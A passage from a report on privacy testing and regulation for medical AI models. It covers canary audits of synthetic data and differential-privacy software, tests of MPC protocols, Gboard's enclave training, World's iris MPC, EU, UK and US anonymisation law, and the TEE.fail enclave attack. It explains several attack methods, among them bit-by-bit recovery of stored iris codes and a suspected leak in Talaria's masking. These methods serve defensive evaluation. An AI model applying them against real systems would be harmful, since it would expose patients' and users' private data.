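1. The tester invents several hundred patients with unusual but possible combinations of values.
2. A random half of them go into a copy of the real table, and the other half stay out.
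3. The hospital runs its whole process on this copy, including tuning, filtering and labelling, and trains a diagnostic model on the result.
4. The tester attacks both the synthetic data and the diagnostic model, and compares the two halves.

Using a copy of the model for the test keeps invented patients out of the one that doctors use. The canaries also need a feature that the generator could pass on, unlike the wrong labels in Zhao and Zhang's study, which disappeared when the generator worked from text descriptions.

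A slower method tests one record more thoroughly. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) describes an attacker who generates many synthetic datasets with and without that record, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 generators for each such attack, which would be impractical for a large image generator.

Canaries can also reveal errors in software meant to provide differential privacy. Ignoring δ, an attack that detects 20 per cent of the canaries at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent shows that $e^{\varepsilon}$ is at least 20, so ε is at least about 3. If the software's stated ε is 1 and the test used enough canaries to rule out chance, the stated value is wrong. This test might have caught the flawed noise generators that Fu and Wang described.

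### Testing a system that runs under MPC

Inversion attacks run slowly through a secure multi-party computation service. When the attacker is a client that follows the protocol, the tester can run most of the attacks on an ordinary copy of the model, which gives nearly the same answers. A few hundred queries to the real service can confirm that the answers match closely. The remaining tests concern the protocol itself.

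To check the opened values, the tester records everything each party receives and compares it with the list of values the protocol is supposed to reveal. This includes the shares sent to the clinic's software, which may contain more than the screen shows. The tester can also send two queries that differ by a known amount. If the masked values the servers reveal always differ by the same amount, the servers are reusing their masks.

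To test what happens when a party breaks the protocol, the tester alters a share at each type of step, as a dishonest client or server could. A protocol with malicious security should stop every time. A semi-honest protocol will usually continue and may return a wrong answer, which shows the hospital how much it depends on the other parties' honesty. In federated learning, the equivalent test is to send one participant a different model and see whether the others notice.

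The tester compares the running time, iteration count, and number and size of messages for training records with those for held-back records. Any consistent difference can reveal whether a record was in the training data. In SIGuard, the number of search steps would have revealed this if it had varied between queries.

These tests can find mistakes in the software, but they cannot show that the organisations running the servers will never collude. To assess that risk, the hospital has to look at who owns the servers, who can log in to them and what is in the contracts.

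### Signs of failure and the meaning of a pass

Some warning signs can appear even when the main attack fails.

| Sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The attack improves when the tester rescales the scores | The defence hides information without removing it | Report the higher figure and try further changes |
| The model is almost certain about unfamiliar inputs | Overconfidence may be misleading the attack | Test with several temperatures and loss functions |
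| The attack works better on training patients than on held-back ones | The model has memorised records | Retrain with DP-SGD or a different generator |
| A value that only one patient has appears in the synthetic data | The generator copies rare values | Withdraw the dataset and use a fixed public list of values |
| Canary detection exceeds the limit set by ε | The noise or the privacy calculation is wrong | Stop the release and check the software |
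| A protocol with malicious security accepts an altered share | The check is missing or faulty | Take the service offline until it is fixed |

If no attack succeeds and none of these signs appears, the hospital has learned only that these attacks, with this access and knowledge, failed against this version of the model. An attack that detects none of a sample of 500 canaries could still have a true detection rate of about 0.6 per cent. Real patients may also be exposed in ways that the canaries are not.

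A failed inversion attack also does not rule out that the model has memorised its training data. Torp found that models that had memorised their training data as fully as possible still resisted image reconstruction, while attackers could reconstruct images from models trained on only 3 per cent of the pixels in their training data. The hospital therefore needs both membership tests and inversion tests, regardless of which gives the more reassuring result.

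The failure of one attack does not show that a stronger one would fail. Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about an individual patient, provided the software is correct and ε is small enough to be meaningful. Without that guarantee, the hospital should repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model or a stronger attack appears. It should also keep the held-back patients out of training so that it can use them in later tests.

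## Systems in use and what data-protection authorities ask for

Few operators publish enough detail to show which safeguard they use, whom it protects against and how strong it is. Google does for Gboard, its Android keyboard, which uses small language models to suggest words and correct typing.

### Gboard's move from secure aggregation to enclaves

For years, phones computed updates to Gboard's models from what their owners typed. Secure aggregation hid each phone's update from Google's servers, and added noise limited how much the finished model could reveal about any one user. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) calls this deployment the largest known use of user-level differential privacy and announces an ε below 1.

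Google has since put a different system into production, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Phones now upload encrypted training examples instead of updates, and all training takes place in enclaves on Google's servers. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the computer's owner cannot read it.

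1. *Publication.* Google enters an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the full text of the training program and fingerprints of the software that may run it.
2. *Upload.* A group of enclaves manages the encryption keys. Each phone checks that their software and the policy are in the log, then encrypts its data and ties the data to that policy.
3. *Attestation.* The processor signs a fingerprint of the software running in the training enclave. The key-managing enclaves release the decryption key only if this fingerprint matches the policy.
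4. *Training.* The program trains the model with differential privacy and releases only noisy results.

Crashes could weaken the guarantee, because restarting from an earlier saved state could let Google rerun a round of training. That would give it a second result from the same data with fresh noise, and averaging the two results would remove some of the noise. The key-managing enclaves therefore record which saved state belongs to the latest release, and the training enclave will not restart the program from any earlier one.

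The new system reaches more people. While training a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones over 38 days. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. In a live test of an English model, with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed as fast as with the existing model and corrected its suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

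The English model's privacy loss also fell by about two-thirds, from 0.641 to 0.215, measured in zCDP, a variant of differential privacy. With δ at 1 in 100,000, the standard conversion gives an ε of about 6.1 for the old model and 3.4 for the new one. Both are well above the figure announced in 2024, so anyone relying on Gboard's guarantee needs the value for the specific model.

The guarantee limits how well someone who extracts the model from a phone could invert it, although Daly and colleagues do not name model inversion as a threat. The enclaves also block the crafted-model attacks on secure aggregation, because Google never sees a gradient without noise and cannot change the program after the upload. But while the old server received only masked updates, Google's servers now hold encrypted copies of the training examples, so someone who broke into the enclaves could read what people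 had typed.

### Irises, emails and health records

World, which issues digital proof that the holder is a unique person, uses MPC to check whether someone has already registered. It turns each iris scan into a string of bits, the iris code, and compares that code with all the stored ones. The Worldcoin Foundation announced in 2024 that it had moved the codes to an MPC system and deleted the old ones. An outside audit, Least Authority's *World* (2024), examined a second version, which uses three servers instead of two. Any two of the three can carry out a comparison, so two that colluded could presumably recover the codes.

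World's choice of operators addresses that risk. According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, the engineering company Nethermind runs the current system with research groups at universities in Germany, South Korea and the United States. Neither World's foundation nor its main developer, Tools for Humanity, runs any of the servers.

The current version also keeps the distances between codes secret, as Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) reports. The distance is the number of bits in which two codes differ, and anyone who can submit codes of their choice and see the distances can work out a stored code. If the stored code is 1011, submitting 0000 gives a distance of 3 and submitting 1000 gives 2, so the first bit must be 1. Repeating this for each bit reveals the whole code.

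World's system makes up to 50 million comparisons per second on graphics processors. This is much faster than the secure inference described earlier because each comparison needs only simple arithmetic and a check against a threshold. The system shows that independent organisations can run MPC at scale, but not that they could run a large neural network with MPC.

Apple uses differential privacy to choose synthetic emails, in a method that closely resembles Private Evolution. A language model without access to anyone's email writes the candidates. A small number of devices, whose owners have agreed to share analytics, then compare the candidates with a few recent emails and vote on them. Each device adds noise to its vote before reporting it. Apple can use the candidates with the most votes, or variations on them, to train and test features such as email summaries.

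This protects the users' emails from Apple itself. When it announced the method, Apple was using it in test versions of its software and planned to extend it. Apple gives no ε, so outsiders can't calculate how much a device's report might reveal. It also doesn't mention model inversion. Google may follow with its own version, since Daly and colleagues list synthetic data among the further uses of their enclaves.

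Synthetic health records are further from routine use. SYNTHIA, a European research project, is developing them for six conditions, including lung cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Its *Scoping the Landscape* reports that the field has no agreed way to measure privacy, and recommends simulated attacks and, where possible, differential privacy. Yalic's *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, a white paper by an industry and research group, also names unclear legal rules and missing benchmarks as obstacles.

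### Why private inference mostly runs on trusted hardware

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing use large language models on servers to process phone users' requests while keeping the requests private. All three use enclaves or similar hardware, according to Daly and colleagues. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes how Google had already used secure hardware to analyse Gboard data on its servers in 2024.

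Speed is probably the main reason for choosing enclaves over MPC. Zhou and colleagues report that protected mode on NVIDIA's Hopper graphics processors adds less than 7 per cent to the time of most language-model queries, and almost nothing for larger models and longer texts. An answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take less than 11. Under the fastest MPC system described earlier, a 200-token answer from a much smaller model would take about half an hour, not counting the time to deliver keys. Enclaves also let one company run the whole service, while MPC with several servers needs independent organisations to run them.

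Customers cannot set up this protection alone because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the provider has to switch it on and let customers check the attestation. But a hospital that runs its own model can rent machines with enclaves from several large cloud companies and verify the attestation itself.

Like MPC, an enclave leaves the answers unchanged, so it does nothing against the insurer in the running example.

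### What an enclave's users must trust

MPC requires the clinic to trust that the servers' operators will not collude, whereas an enclave requires it to trust the processor's manufacturer, the people who guard the building and the software inside the enclave. Publishing that software helps only if someone competent reviews the code.

Physical access is the hardest problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a processor and its memory. The memory encryption always turns the same content at the same address into the same ciphertext, and these repetitions let the researchers extract secret keys from enclaves on current Intel and AMD processors. They also obtained attestation keys, which an attacker can use to make an unprotected machine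 look like a genuine enclave. The clinic's software would then send an X-ray to that machine without detecting the substitution.

The attacker must be able to open the server and control its operating system. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of these products' protection. This exclusion is awkward for the hospital because the cloud company it wants to guard against owns the building and the machines.

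Software running on the same machine can sometimes infer secrets from timing or memory use without breaking the encryption. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have known weaknesses. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) excludes side channels and physical attacks from the threats that its system, Talaria, is meant to withstand.

Talaria is designed to reduce the memory that enclaves need. An enclave keeps the prompt and carries out the steps that need no weights. It adds a random mask to each hidden state and sends the result to an ordinary graphics processor, which multiplies it by the weights. The enclave then removes the mask's effect. In tests, this lowered the share of tokens recovered by existing attacks from over 97.5 per cent to 1.34 per cent.

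The masking equations still seem to leave a gap. Every mask is a combination of base vectors that the cloud provider knows, and there are fewer of these than numbers in a hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, (5, 3), and the only base vector is (1, 2). With a mask of (4, 8), the provider sees (9, 11). Doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives 18 − 11 = 7. The same calculation on the true values also gives 10 − 3 = 7, because the mask cancels out. As Thomas and colleagues showed with shuffled values, even one such weighted sum can be enough to tell candidate tokens apart. A cloud provider that holds the model's weights could therefore try their matching attack here.

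### When a model counts as anonymous in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. To decide whether information is anonymous, a company has to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, addressed AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The Board expects authorities to decide case by case and to examine the developer's documentation.

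In the Opinion, the Board lists model inversion among the attacks that tests should cover, along with membership inference, attribute inference, reconstruction and the repetition of training data. It also asks how the developer selected and reduced the data, and whether training used methods such as differential privacy. Models built to provide information about the people in their training data cannot count as anonymous, which seems to rule out most of the face recognition models in the attacks described earlier.

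The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 4 September 2025 (case C-413/23 P) that data with codes instead of names are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient could realistically identify the people. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names and kept the key. The agency still had to tell people who would receive their data, because that duty depends on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

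The judgment suggests that a server holding only one random-looking share of an X-ray may not hold personal data. This argument fails if the server's operator could easily get the missing share, for instance because one company runs both servers. The X-ray remains personal data for the hospital, which still has to tell patients about who will process it.

The EDPB has since drafted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which were open for comment until 30 October 2026. According to Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'*, the draft also treats anonymity as specific to the recipient. Her analysis concerns genetic data, where a relative's DNA can help identify someone. Keeping the dataset away from relatives does not remove this risk, because another recipient might have access to the relatives' genetic information. A hospital that releases records with a genetic marker would have to take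 this into account, although one marker is far less identifying than a whole genome.

A method that an authority accepts in one case may not be enough in another. In a letter about Google's duty to share search data with competitors, the Board's chair, Talus (2026), warned that the proposed measures might not achieve anonymity in different legal or practical circumstances.

EU law may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission wanted to write the recipient's perspective into the definition of personal data. The member states agreed their own position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes (White,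 *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the current definition still applies.

Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over data it had wrongly treated as anonymous, according to *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026), an article from a training company.

### Guidance in Britain and the United States

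The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies in 2023, covering MPC, federated learning, enclaves, synthetic data and differential privacy. The ICO stresses that none of them makes an otherwise unlawful use of data lawful. It warns that some methods of generating synthetic data are vulnerable to model inversion, membership inference and attribute disclosure. It suggests removing unusual records or protecting them with differential privacy.

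The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, March 2025), which are not binding on companies, treat ε as only one part of a privacy claim. An evaluator also needs to know whether the guarantee covers a record or a person, who sees the data before the noise is added, and whether the software is correct. The flawed noise generators that Fu and Wang found would fail such an evaluation even with a small stated ε.

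NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2, also March 2025) covers reconstruction, membership inference, model extraction and property inference. Property inference means learning general facts about the training data, such as the share of patients who have a disease. Of these attacks, differential privacy is designed to limit only reconstruction and membership inference.

### The evidence for each safeguard

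Under these tests, the hospital needs different evidence for each safeguard. None of the authorities sets a single value of ε below which a model or dataset automatically counts as anonymous.

| Safeguard | Evidence to show | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Secure inference under MPC | Who runs each server, contracts against collusion, the security proof and an outside audit | That the answers, and the weights if anyone else can get them, do not reveal training data |
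| Secure aggregation | The minimum number of participants per sum, checks that all of them get the same model, and protection against invented participants | That the sums and the finished model do not reveal records |
| Enclave | Attestation records, published software, prompt security updates and control over physical access | The same as for secure inference |
| Synthetic data without a guarantee | Attacks on the dataset and on the final model, with separate results for unusual patients | That a stronger attack, or an attacker with more knowledge, would not succeed |
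| Synthetic data with differential privacy | ε and δ, the unit they cover, every use of the real records, and tests of the software | That ε is small enough for the most sensitive attribute |

The hospital needs the attack tests described earlier or a differential privacy guarantee to establish that the finished model is anonymous. The evidence for MPC, secure aggregation and enclaves cannot establish this.

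### Is synthetic data personal data?

Lawyers broadly agree that training a synthetic-data generator on patient records uses personal data and needs a legal basis, but they disagree about whether the output is also personal data.

Vallevik and Marshall, researchers at the risk-management company DNV, argue in SYNTHIA's *Navigating the Grey Zone* that synthetic data can very often count as anonymous even though some risk always remains. Their test is based on what information an attacker could get (opportunity), what the attacker would gain (motivation), and how much time, money and skill the attack would take (effort). They reject the assumption that an attacker has access to all possible data.

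Under a stricter reading, the worst case matters more. The Board's demand that the chance of extraction be insignificant could support this reading, as could experiments in which a few unusual people were exposed while the results looked safe on average. Differential privacy suits this reading because its guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every other record. A dataset could therefore pass the pragmatic test but fail the strict one.

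The two readings could agree about the insurer, because it already has the patient's claims file, could profit from knowing the marker, and can carry out the attack with two queries. If the hospital treated only one patient with a rare disease and the insurer knows this, even the pragmatic test would count against synthetic records that reveal that patient's marker.

In harder cases, whether synthetic data is personal data can depend on who holds it. The same table might be anonymous for a research group without access to the original records but personal data for the hospital, which can compare each synthetic row with those records. If the group publishes the table, it has to consider everyone who might download it.

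The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend that developers consider synthetic data as a way to use less personal data. They list replacing real data with synthetic data and anonymising data as separate options, so a developer cannot assume that the law will treat synthetic data as anonymous.
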